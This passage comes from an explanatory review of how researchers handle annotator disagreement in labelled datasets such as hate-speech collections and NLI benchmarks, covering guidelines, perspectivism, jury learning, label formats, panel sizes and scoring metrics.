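| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Ignore your own feelings; detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

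The control group had a definition and a question about criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who were reporting their personal feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. So a short definition was not enough to make people set their own views aside, and most of the gain in agreement came from the detailed guidelines.

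These figures overstate how much people usually disagree about hate speech, because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. They also recruited equal numbers of men and women in the hope of more disagreement. Even so, the experiment shows that detailed rules can produce high agreement on posts that divide people who judge for themselves. It doesn't show that the rules were good, since agreement doesn't measure correctness.

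The agreement figures also reveal something about the original labels. The chance agreement implied by each row is:

Pₑ = (Pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

For the descriptive group, the agreement expected by chance is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.67, which implies that annotators used the two labels in a ratio of roughly four to one. The ratio is similar in the other groups. But the earlier annotators' majority votes had split the posts equally, 100 hateful and 100 not, so annotators in every group must have disagreed with some of those votes, whether or not they had detailed rules.

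Many datasets fall between the descriptive and prescriptive types. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven English collections of abusive language and could not clearly place two of them. One gave annotators eleven detailed criteria for hate speech, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag", and each annotator had to decide what was problematic. Labels like these are hard to use because they record neither the annotators' own views nor a consistent policy. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most existing hate-speech datasets should ideally be prescriptive, because their purpose is to train programs that give a yes or no. Descriptive labels could instead train a program to estimate how many people would find a post hateful.

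The working definition of natural language inference (NLI) refers to what a person would *typically* infer, but annotators are usually told to rely on their own judgment. The instructions therefore don't make clear what annotators should report when they would draw an inference but suspect that most people wouldn't.

### The case for resolving every disagreement

In *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) take the strictest view of disagreement. They argue that it is a sign of a badly designed or described task, unless researchers set out to collect different viewpoints, and that ground-truth labels should have an agreement score of 1. In their view, discarding disputed items throws away useful data, and a majority vote or one person's final decision hides the flaw that caused the dispute.

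Their alternative is a procedure for reaching consensus. Researchers first settle the question they want to answer, write guidelines, and make sure the annotators share an understanding of the key concepts. The annotators then label alone and compare results. They trace each disagreement to its cause, which may be an unclear instruction, unequal knowledge of the subject, inconsistent labelling by one person, a different interpretation of the text, or a careless mistake. If the guidelines are at fault, the researchers revise them, and the annotators may have to relabel even items they had agreed on.

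One team used the procedure to judge whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine were evidence of his views on knowledge. Some paragraphs only described other philosophers' views, so the team added a rule that these didn't count. On another paragraph, one annotator thought Quine was defending a view and two were not convinced. After a discussion, the first annotator conceded. Agreement rose from a kappa of about 0.65 to 1.

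A second team checked how articles on the history of philosophy chose their sources and how broad their claims were. Agreement started at about 0.71, and the team also resolved every disagreement. Of these disagreements, 62% came from people labelling similar items inconsistently, 21% from unclear instructions, 10% from unequal expertise and 7% from slips. The team had not defined "wide-scope claim" in advance, and kappa was only about 0.45 on the two questions that used the term.

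The second case is good evidence that some disagreement is avoidable, because none of the disagreement there seems to have come from two defensible readings of an article. The final score of 1 is weaker evidence, because the procedure continues until people agree or give up. In a face-to-face discussion, someone may also give way because they are less stubborn, even if they were right. The score would be stronger evidence if a separate team had followed the same steps and reached the same labels, but the two teams worked on different tasks.

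Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020), in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, give another reason not to assume that a split among annotators reflects a range of valid judgments. They studied sentences with an unstated action, such as "I started a new book", where the speaker may be reading the book or writing it. For each NLI item, they used a sentence from a collection of books as the hypothesis and removed the verb that named the action to make the premise. Three annotators labelled each of 76 pairs. All of them had a perfect score on a test, but their agreement (kappa) was only 0.24, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 in similar projects.

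In one premise, someone puts a sack of biscuits on a counter "right as the young man finished his case". The hypothesis is that he finished *pleading* his case. One annotator chose entailment, one neutral and one contradiction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the annotator who chose entailment thought of a legal case, the one who chose contradiction thought of a briefcase, and the one who chose neutral thought of both. They say neutral is arguably correct. In their view, people settle on one scenario and find it hard to imagine another, so the split doesn't mean all three answers are right.

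Liu and colleagues' results support part of this explanation, since most people accepted alternative readings of an ambiguous sentence once they saw them. Elazar and colleagues therefore propose training annotators, or letting them discuss what each had imagined. But when the researchers labelled some of the items themselves, they agreed about as little as the crowd had, even though they knew about the problem.

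Neutral is also not clearly the correct label. The writer's original sentence said "pleading", so the annotator who chose entailment had understood what the writer meant. Entailment is also correct if the label should reflect what most readers would infer and most of them think of a legal case. Neutral is correct if an inference has to hold on every reasonable reading. Discussion would help annotators notice both readings, but someone would still need to tell them which standard to use.

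### What a rule decides

Oortwijn and colleagues discuss an example of how a rule can determine which answer counts as correct. Annotators in an earlier study had to say how many missiles explode, and their answers included "some", "most" and "all". The answer is "some" if the question is about missiles that actually explode, "most" if it is about missiles that are able to explode, because a few are faulty, and "all" if it is about what missiles are for. None of these answers was a mistake. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend specifying the question, which would produce agreement, but on a different answer for each version of the question.

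A dataset built this way has a single right answer for each item only because the designer picked one of several possible questions. That does no harm if users know which one. Röttger and colleagues count this visibility as an advantage of prescriptive annotation, because people can read the guidelines and challenge the belief behind them. The choice is hidden when the labels circulate without the guidelines, or when the guidelines are too vague to show which question the designer picked.

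A change in wording can also change people's answers when the facts stay the same. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Balagopalan and colleagues showed people the same outfits but asked some whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code that used the same description. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code prohibited. They may have hesitated because breaking a rule can lead to punishment. A designer who used the factual labels to enforce the dress code would therefore be stricter than the people who supplied them.

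Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue in *Position* (2026) that every ground truth depends on choices of this kind, so a project's ground truth is one of many that its makers could have constructed. Their examples come mostly from subjects that look objective. In a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if an image showed the same place before the impact. The catalogue probably omits some fresh craters because no spacecraft had photographed those places beforehand.

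Another example is a collection of mushroom descriptions that researchers have used to test programs since the 1980s. Its creators classed every mushroom as edible or poisonous, and put those of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This is a sensible precaution for people who eat mushrooms, but the dataset no longer shows which ones were unknown. A program that labels them poisonous is scored as correct, even though nobody had established that they were.

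In a third case, a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. The researchers then merged the types into five and trained a new program, which was right 92% of the time. Merging two types removes every error of mistaking one for the other, so the higher score doesn't mean that the second set of labels is truer. Högberg and colleagues say that the right set depends on the purpose, for example on which differences matter for landing a rover.

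Högberg and colleagues show that people choose the categories, the evidence and the labellers. That doesn't make all the resulting labels equally good, because a label can still be wrong by the standard its makers chose. They still want researchers to make ground truths more reliable for a stated use, and they recommend building several for the same problem and checking whether conclusions change. This takes more work but would show how much the conclusions depend on the designer's choices.

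### Perspectivism

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should take account of several people's judgments of each item, an approach it calls perspectivism. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect many judgments but may still reduce them to a single label, for instance by a weighted vote or after a meeting in which every expert has a say. Under strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the judgments when they train or test a program.

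Weak perspectivism is close to taking a majority vote among enough people, so someone who believes that every item has one true answer can accept it as a way to find that answer. Only strong perspectivism conflicts with the usual practice. Basile and colleagues recommend letting each person choose several labels, including a "none of these" option, and using at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no question so that a clear majority can emerge if there is one.

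They extend the approach beyond matters of opinion, citing studies in which specialists often disagreed. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for finding signs of restricted blood flow in recordings of brain activity. Such low agreement is a good reason to ask several doctors, but a weaker reason to treat every answer as valid, since a patient's brain either is or isn't short of blood. In these cases, keeping all the answers is useful mainly because it shows how uncertain a diagnosis is.

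Questions about harm or offence are different, because there may be no further fact for the annotators to discover. Basile and colleagues argue that a majority vote on such questions presents the majority's opinion as if it were objective, and that keeping individual labels lets minority views be represented. Individual labels can do this only if people with those views are among the annotators.

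### Which people to ask

Röttger and colleagues point out that a designer who wants descriptive labels has to choose a population, as in any survey. For one dataset of online harassment, researchers asked women journalists to label messages directed at them. For another, they recruited feminist activists alongside ordinary online annotators. The journalists and activists do not represent the public, but a designer may want their judgments because they know more about the abuse or suffer more from it.

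Most datasets have too few labels per item to represent a large population. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a random panel of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of its members. Even a panel that includes one member can't show how the whole group would answer. Röttger and colleagues mention a study of toxic language in which Sap and colleagues collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 items. If the sample was random, that is enough people to estimate opinion on an item to within about four percentage points.

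Online annotators are not a random sample either. Fleisig and colleagues report that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for such tasks, are disproportionately young and white. Projects often let people label as many items as they like, so a few prolific annotators can supply much of a dataset. When researchers combine the labels by majority vote, the results agree more often with white annotators' labels than with those of other annotators.

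It also matters who judges chatbots' answers. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and train the chatbot to give answers like the preferred ones. In an early example cited by Högberg and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues used the judgments of 40 contractors to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They acknowledged that the contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

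People can prefer different chatbot answers without having conflicting values, however. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one person who prefers an answer because it is concise and another who prefers a different answer because it is not discriminatory. A third answer could satisfy both people by being concise and not discriminatory. Asking only which answer is "better" hides this because it combines several questions. But if one person thinks that a chatbot should answer a request and another thinks that it should refuse, no response will satisfy both.

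Fleisig and colleagues argue that giving each user a chatbot that suits their preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide when this is appropriate. It is helpful to adjust a scientific explanation to a student's level, but not to change the facts to support a user's false beliefs.

### How much a person's group predicts

Some groups label differently on average. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic, and that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In a comparison of eight countries, people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful.

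A difference between group averages may be a poor guide to individual judgments. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group find a comment toxic. Guessing each person's label from their group's majority would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing blindly. The 20-point gap would be striking in a survey, but two in five people would still disagree with their group's majority.

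The research that Fleisig and colleagues review is consistent with this. In one study of hate speech, gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict labels effectively. Another study found no significant differences between men and women across several language tasks. In Fleisig and colleagues' own earlier work, race was important for predicting disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education were not. People's use of social media, and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem, helped a great deal with prediction.

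Opinions about toxic content unsurprisingly predict how people label it, since the two questions are so close. So a designer who balances a panel by age and gender may still end up with people who mostly think alike about the subject. Fleisig and colleagues recommend asking annotators about whatever is likely to divide them on the particular task. They also note that language can matter, citing Venezuelan annotators whose supposed errors in labelling images arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

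Fleisig and colleagues also give a reason for including different groups that doesn't depend on prediction. They think people from a range of backgrounds should be heard *even if they often agree*. On this view, a dataset that left out a community would be worse even if its labels came out the same. The argument is persuasive when the labels will affect what people may say or how a chatbot treats them. It is weaker for the parachute pair, because nobody's interests depend on whether the person is "falling to safety". The reason to keep both answers in that case is that both are defensible.

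Inclusion has drawbacks for the people included. Members of small groups may be asked often to label abuse aimed at their group, and gain little from the resulting program. Detailed records of who gave which label can also make individuals easier to identify.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires the designer to state whose judgments count. Röttger and colleagues describe it as a method for predicting how a group of annotators with specified characteristics would judge a piece of content. It borrows from recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what a person and similar people have liked. Jury learning can likewise learn from similar annotators, so it needs fewer labels from each one.

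The choice of jury matters. Suppose the program predicts that each member of group A has an 80% chance of calling a comment toxic, and each member of group B a 30% chance.

| Jury of 12 | Expected votes for "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 6 from A, 6 from B | 6.6 |
| 3 from A, 9 from B | 5.1 |
| 1 from A, 11 from B | 4.1 |

The comment is likely to count as toxic only with the first jury. A designer who wants the jury to mirror a population in which group A is a small minority would choose the last jury. If group A is the target of the comment, a designer who thinks targets should have more say would choose the first. An ordinary majority vote involves the same choice, but the designer makes it without noticing, by accepting whoever signs up for the work.

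Stating a jury's composition lets other people object to it but doesn't justify it. The method also predicts votes on a new comment without asking anyone about it. If groups predict individual labels as weakly as some of the studies suggest, a jury specified only by age and gender may poorly reflect the people it is meant to represent.

Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labelling, in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, in which some people's views count for more. Medical questions call for experts, but labelling should be more democratic when it applies a community's rules to its own members. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as a kind of expertise, so a member of a community may be the expert on whether a phrase insults it. Designers have to choose a point in this range for each task, and the researchers ask them to state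 their choice.

### The objection from prejudice

If a dataset should preserve minority views, it seems that it should also preserve racist ones. An annotator who marks a harmless post as toxic because of the writer's dialect is reporting a sincere judgment, and may give the same label every time. That judgment can then pass tests of reproducibility and consistency as well as any other.

Part of the answer is that recording a judgment doesn't mean endorsing it. A survey of racist attitudes has to include racist answers, and a descriptive dataset can show who holds such views and which posts provoke them. The objection is more serious when someone uses the labels to decide which posts to remove.

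A majority vote excludes prejudice only when most annotators are free of it. Fleisig and colleagues note that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". In statistics, an annotator is biased if their labels tend to differ from the true value, and researchers often use the group's average as that value. In ordinary speech, a biased person is prejudiced. If prejudice leads most annotators to misjudge a dialect, the one who understands it will look statistically biased. Discarding labels far from the average would then remove that annotator's labels, which are the best ones.

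Some prejudiced labels are also mistakes by the annotator's own standards. Fleisig and colleagues report that people judged posts differently when they learned the writer's probable race or dialect. If an annotator mistakes a friendly expression for an insult, and would withdraw the label after learning how speakers of the dialect use it, the mistake is of the same kind as misreading a premise. But Röttger and colleagues say that prompting annotators with this information reduces racial bias without eliminating it, so some of these judgments would remain.

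A designer has to set limits on acceptable disagreement to exclude invalid judgments. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bird, which people might reasonably label "bird" or "painting" but not "cat". They acknowledge that limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and complain that researchers who defend multiple perspectives usually leave them unstated. A designer could, for example, rule that a writer's dialect is never a reason to call a post toxic, and exclude labels based on it. The designer can't tell from a label alone why an annotator chose it, so would need explanations from annotators, or pairs of posts that differ only in dialect.

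A rule like this is prescriptive, even if the designer otherwise wants people's own views. Pluralists can accept it without contradiction, because believing that a question has several acceptable answers doesn't commit anyone to accepting every answer. Palomaki and colleagues already excluded labels that failed the task's standard of quality, however many people chose them. But pluralists can't derive the limit from the labels themselves, because asking more people would only measure more precisely how common a prejudice is.

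## How should a range of judgments be recorded?

Once a designer has decided whose judgments count and which answers to rule out, they need a format for recording the remaining answers. One MNLI item in Jiang and de Marneffe's sample is hard to record in any format. Its premise is that a park "was established in 1935 and was given Corbett's name after India became independent", and its hypothesis is that the park "used to be named after Corbett". Of 100 annotators, 36 chose entailment, 34 neutral and 30 contradiction.

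Much of the split probably comes from "used to". Taken literally, it means only that the park had the name at some point, which the premise supports. But it normally suggests that the park no longer has the name, and the premise mentions no later change. A reader who accepts the suggestion will choose neutral if they think the park might have been renamed again, and contradiction if they assume it kept the name. Jiang and de Marneffe also think the label depends on when a reader imagines the hypothesis being true. They say the hypothesis is entailed as of 1935 or earlier, but this doesn't fit the premise, because the park got the name only after independence.

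### One item in seven formats

| Format | Record for the Corbett item | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Entailment | The other 64 votes |
| Label distribution | 36% entailment, 34% neutral, 30% contradiction | Why people chose each label |
| Graded score | 0.53, where 0 is false and 1 is true | Whether people disagreed |
| Set of acceptable labels | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | How many people chose each label, and why |
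| "Complicated" label | Complicated | Which labels people chose |
| Explicit readings | "Had the name at some time": entailment. "Had it but no longer does": neutral or contradiction | How many people had each reading in mind |
| Individual answers with explanations | 100 labels, each with a reason | A short summary |

The majority label is the worst record of this item. If five people each chose a label with the probabilities found among the hundred, entailment would get a majority 25% of the time, neutral 22% and contradiction 16%. No label would get a majority the other 37% of the time.

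The distribution has an entropy of 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three labels, so no answer dominates. But the numbers don't show that two of the labels depend on what "used to" suggests. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues argue that neither the majority vote nor the vote shares reliably represent the uncertainty in an item's labels. They propose a statistical model that infers "true" underlying classes from the votes, which helps only if the items fall into such classes.

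A graded score is the average of people's estimates of how likely the hypothesis is. The score of 0.53 in the table is a rough equivalent that counts entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. A hypothesis that everyone labelled neutral would score 0.5, so the score barely distinguishes a three-way split from complete agreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* similarly criticises Uncertain Natural Language Inference, a 2020 framework for predicting such scores, for predicting the average response rather than the range of interpretations.

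Recording each person's answer with an explanation, as LiveNLI does, preserves the most information. Researchers can calculate a majority label or a distribution from individual answers, but can't recover the individual answers from either. The explanations can also show when people chose the same label for different reasons. For example, one person might choose contradiction for the Corbett item because the park still has the name, and another because they read "used to" as referring to its original name.

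The drawback of having many annotators label and explain every item is the time it takes. If each annotator spent three minutes on an item, a hundred annotators would need 2,500 hours in total for 500 items.

### Counting votes or judging answers

For most projects, the main choice is between a distribution and a set of acceptable labels. A distribution records how many people gave each answer, and a set records which answers meet the task's standard. In a distribution, the single vote for "prevents" in Palomaki and colleagues' riboflavin example looks like a mistake. A set can include that label, but only if someone judges it acceptable. Requiring a minimum number of votes avoids the need for a judge, but it excludes rare labels, even valid ones.

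Designers can get closer to recording the set of reasonable labels by changing the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where a person picks one option, with response sets, where they pick every option that is reasonable. If the instructions leave room for several answers, forced choice captures less information. Suppose 97 of 100 people prefer one label and 3 prefer another, but 80 would accept the second label as reasonable. Forced choice would give the second label 3% support, and response sets would give it 80%.

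In practice, the labels people choose could differ greatly from the labels they would accept. Liu and colleagues found that most people accepted alternative readings of an ambiguous sentence once they saw them. But LiveNLI's annotators usually chose only one label even though they could choose several, perhaps because they didn't consider the others. A designer could ask about each label separately, although this would take longer and some people would accept almost anything. Response sets also still depend on counting votes, so they can't show that a label is acceptable when most people wrongly reject it.

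### Setting a cutoff

Jiang and de Marneffe used cutoffs to turn ChaosNLI's hundred votes per item into sets:

- If one label had more than 80 votes, it was the item's only label.
- If no label reached 60 votes, every label with at least 20 votes counted.
- If the most popular label had between 60 and 80 votes, they left the item out because it was unclear whether agreement was high or low.

The last rule excluded the item about Sir James's nod, which 63 people had labelled as entailment. The rules left 893 of the 1,599 MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Of these, 289 had one label, 528 had two, and 76, including the Corbett item, had all three.

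Whether a label passes a cutoff can depend on a single vote. In one item, the premise says that diners persevere until a packed restaurant lets them eat off the floor, and the hypothesis is that they had to do so because all the seats were stolen. The votes were 57 for neutral, 23 for entailment and 20 for contradiction, so all three labels met the 20-vote cutoff. One vote fewer would have removed contradiction. If exactly 20% of the population would choose contradiction, a new panel of 100 would give it fewer than 20 votes about 46% of the time. Entailment also passed, although it is hard to defend because nothing in the premise suggests theft.

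Other defensible labels did not qualify under the rules. 82 annotators judged that "Oh, sorry, wrong church" entails that the speaker had entered the wrong church, and 17 chose neutral. Neutral is reasonable, since the speaker might have telephoned or misread a map, but only entailment counted as correct.

Jiang and de Marneffe needed more training data, so they added MNLI items with only five votes. An item got a single label if all five people agreed, and multiple labels if at least two labels each got two or more votes. This is stricter than requiring 20 votes out of 100, because a label that 20% of people would choose gets two or more votes out of five only 26% of the time. An item with five votes can't have three labels under this rule, because that would take six votes.

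### Predicting the labels

Jiang and de Marneffe trained two versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the combined data. The four-way version classified each item as entailment, neutral, contradiction or "complicated", the category for all items with more than one label. The multilabel version predicted separately whether each of the three standard labels applied. For comparison, they trained a third model on label distributions and converted its predictions to labels by keeping every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.2.

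| Share of items exactly right | Jiang and de Marneffe's program | Program trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way | 67% | 64% |
| Multilabel, all items | 59% | 59% |
| Multilabel, items with one label | 69% | 78% |
| Multilabel, items with two labels | 46% | 30% |
| Multilabel, items with three labels | 11% | 5% |

The four-way program seldom confused the standard labels with each other. In its best run, it did so for 36 of 1,185 items, but it labelled another 321 of them complicated. It also gave a single standard label to 279 of the 771 complicated items. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute these errors to the variety of items in the complicated class, which includes vague words, unclear references and probable inferences. An earlier sentiment analysis project did worse on a similar class, with an F1 score of 0.16 compared with 0.62 for Jiang and de Marneffe's program.

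They prefer the multilabel format because it shows which labels are in dispute and because the multilabel program had higher average recall (the share of correct labels that it found), at 83% compared with 68% for the four-way program. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they cover different classes. A program that always gave all three labels would have perfect recall, but 81% of the labels that the multilabel program gave were correct, so it wasn't simply giving all three every time.

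The program's mistakes also partly reflect the cutoffs. For example, it gave both entailment and neutral for the item about the wrong church, which counted as an error. Neither program performed well enough to replace annotators, although current models may do much better. Jiang and de Marneffe instead suggest using such programs to predict which items people will dispute, and spending more of the annotation budget on those.

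### Writing out the readings

Jayaweera and Dorr argue in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that predicting a distribution leaves out why people disagree. They propose a system with four stages:

1. Decide whether the premise or hypothesis is ambiguous.
2. Identify the type of ambiguity.
3. Write a clearer version for each reading.
4. Label each version separately.

In one example, the premise is that John likes Mary and the hypothesis is that he doesn't know her. This looks like a contradiction, but if John admires Mary from a distance, as a fan admires a celebrity, the label should be neutral. A system that kept the two readings separate could give both labels and the reason for each.

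They focus on ambiguity in the text because a program can look for it without information about the annotators or their instructions. They also argue that better guidelines can fix many other disagreements. In fact-checking, listing a claim's possible readings would let a program report that the claim is true in one sense and misleading in another, which is more useful than a 50–50 score.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write clearer versions of ambiguous sentences from their dataset of 1,645 examples. People judged only 32% of its rewrites correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure is a poor guide to how well current models would do. Liu and colleagues also showed that a multilabel program could identify real political claims that were misleading because they were ambiguous.

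The Corbett item could be rewritten as "The park has had Corbett's name at some time", which the premise entails, or as "The park once had Corbett's name but no longer does". Even if everyone who chose neutral or contradiction had the second reading in mind, rewriting the item would still leave them split 34 to 30, because they differ over whether a park is likely to have kept its name.

Jayaweera and Dorr count such probable inferences as a type of ambiguity, but rewriting doesn't resolve them in the same way. Changing the text to say that Sir James "nodded in agreement" would produce consensus by adding a fact the original leaves out. Where the words are ambiguous, it would be better to write out each reading, then record how likely people think the hypothesis is under each one. This could become unwieldy, since a pair with three independent two-way ambiguities would need eight versions.

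The proposal is also untested. Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no dataset labels NLI items by type of ambiguity, and that no established method separates ambiguity from other causes of disagreement. They suggest starting with Liu and colleagues' rewrites and LiveNLI's explanations.

### How many votes an item needs

A distribution from a small panel may be wrong by chance. If a share p of the population would choose a label, the standard error of the share in a panel of n people is:

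SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If the annotator population is evenly split on an item, the standard error of the observed proportion is 0.22 with five annotators and 0.05 with a hundred. Nearly a third of five-person panels would divide four to one on such an item, making the answer look fairly clear.

The table shows two other risks. The panel sizes are odd so that a vote between two labels can't be tied.

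| Panel size | Standard error for an even split | Chance of missing a view that 10% hold | Chance that the minority side of a 60–40 split wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 51 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.05 | Under 0.001 | 0.02 |

A group of about twenty annotators will usually include someone who holds a given view if a tenth of people hold it, but it is too small to show reliably which side of a 60–40 split is the majority. Both estimates assume that the annotators are a random sample of the relevant population. If they are recruited in an unrepresentative way, even a hundred annotators would give a precise estimate of a different population's judgments.

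The number of votes needed per item also depends on what the labels are for. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a model on ChaosNLI with between 3 and 100 votes per item, then measured how closely its predictions matched people's distributions and how well its uncertainty tracked which items people disputed. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to full 100-vote distributions was achieved with each number of votes.

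| Votes per item | Matching the distribution | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few votes are usually enough to estimate the share of the most popular label, which has the largest effect on the match. Identifying disputed items also requires estimating the smaller shares, which takes more votes. Entropies calculated from three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with those calculated from a hundred, compared with 0.85 for twenty votes. The percentages are somewhat optimistic because Kohli always used all hundred votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, and a project that could afford only ten votes per item wouldn't have those.

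### More votes or more items

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the results don't show whether it is better to collect a thousand labels as ten votes on each of 100 items or one vote on each of 1,000. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that one label per item is best for finding out which of two programs is more accurate on a yes-or-no task, provided the total number of labels is large enough. They also searched more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception with fewer labels.

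If annotators are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The better program's average lead depends on how far the labels exceed chance, measured by 2q − 1, where q is their accuracy. Taking the majority raises this from 0.60 to 0.79, a factor of 1.32. Spreading the same number of labels over three times as many items reduces the sampling error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is a bigger gain.

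The proof assumes that each item has a correct label, and that an annotator is more likely than not to choose it. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one most of the annotator population would give. The parachute pair may have no such label. Dorner and Hardt also say the result can fail if unlabelled items are expensive, or if labelling errors happen to favour the worse program.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation when researchers care about the whole distribution of labels. They simulated pairs of programs, one deliberately worse than the other, and looked for the smallest budget that would reveal a significant difference. Their measures included accuracy against the most popular label and total variation, which is the share of votes that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The table gives the results for three of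 their datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

When the metric was accuracy, the best plan was to label as many items as possible, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. For total variation, the best plan was to collect many labels per item, with a smaller total budget. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that collecting as many as a hundred responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible for the same total cost.

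Copying these numbers directly would be unwise. At 120 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover about eight comments, far too few to represent the variety of what people post. Pandita and colleagues also calculated which plan gave the narrowest confidence intervals. For total variation on these three datasets, the best plans used only five to seven labels per item, which would spread the same 1,000 labels over at least 140 comments. They had not checked the simulations against newly collected data because their laboratory could not afford to.

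Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the research for a general audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough, but that three to five annotators per item are often too few and more than ten are often necessary. Those numbers of annotators apply when researchers want to capture the range of opinion. For accuracy against a majority label, their own results favour more items.

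Labelling more items can also be the better choice when the goal is to predict a larger panel's answers. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined how well a few people's labels do this, using three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. The first extra vote on an item improved predictions two to three times as much as the second. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14.

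Designers can combine the two approaches by collecting a few votes on every item and then more on those that look disputed. Nie and colleagues did this for most of ChaosNLI, choosing items on which only three of five annotators had agreed. *Who and What?* (2026), which supports perspectivism, acknowledges that research groups with little funding may be unable to collect many labels per item and suggests that they concentrate on particular sets of items. But a disputed item may look clear in the first round. If a fifth of people would give a second answer, a group of three annotators will include none of them about half the time.

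Language models cost less than human annotators, but adding them provides less information than adding the same number of people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label the ChaosNLI items and compared the models' combined distributions with those of the hundred people. The models' distributions had the same error as a random sample of 2.3 human labels per item for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for abductive inference. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their labels didn't cancel the errors. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about four human labels per item.

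## How are models trained and scored without a single right answer?

Most NLI programs calculate a probability for every label but report only the most probable one. Accuracy depends only on whether this label matches the gold label. Suppose two models judge the parachute pair, on which a hundred people split evenly.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
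| Model A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Both models choose entailment, so they get the same accuracy score. Their answer matches the original gold label, but one more vote for neutral among the hundred would have made them both wrong. Accuracy doesn't show that Model A, unlike the other model, almost rules out an answer that half the people gave.

### Scoring the whole distribution

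Total variation distance, which Pandita and colleagues used in their simulations, compares the model's probabilities q with the human shares p:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is ½ × (0.40 + 0.42 + 0.02) = 0.42 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B. The score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions have no label in common.

Cross-entropy measures how surprising people's answers are if the model's probabilities are right:

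CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Model A scores 1.32 nats and Model B scores 0.76 nats. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The lowest possible score on this pair is 0.69, for a model that gives each answer a probability of one half.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggested reporting cross-entropy against human ratings, and the first two rounds of the Learning with Disagreements competition used it. The organisers dropped it for the third round. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, cite earlier work showing that it has counterintuitive properties. The best possible score depends on the item. Lower scores are better, so a perfect prediction for the parachute pair (0.69) looks worse than a prediction that gives only 60% probability to a label everyone chose (0.51). Cross-entropy is also infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label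 that even one person chose.

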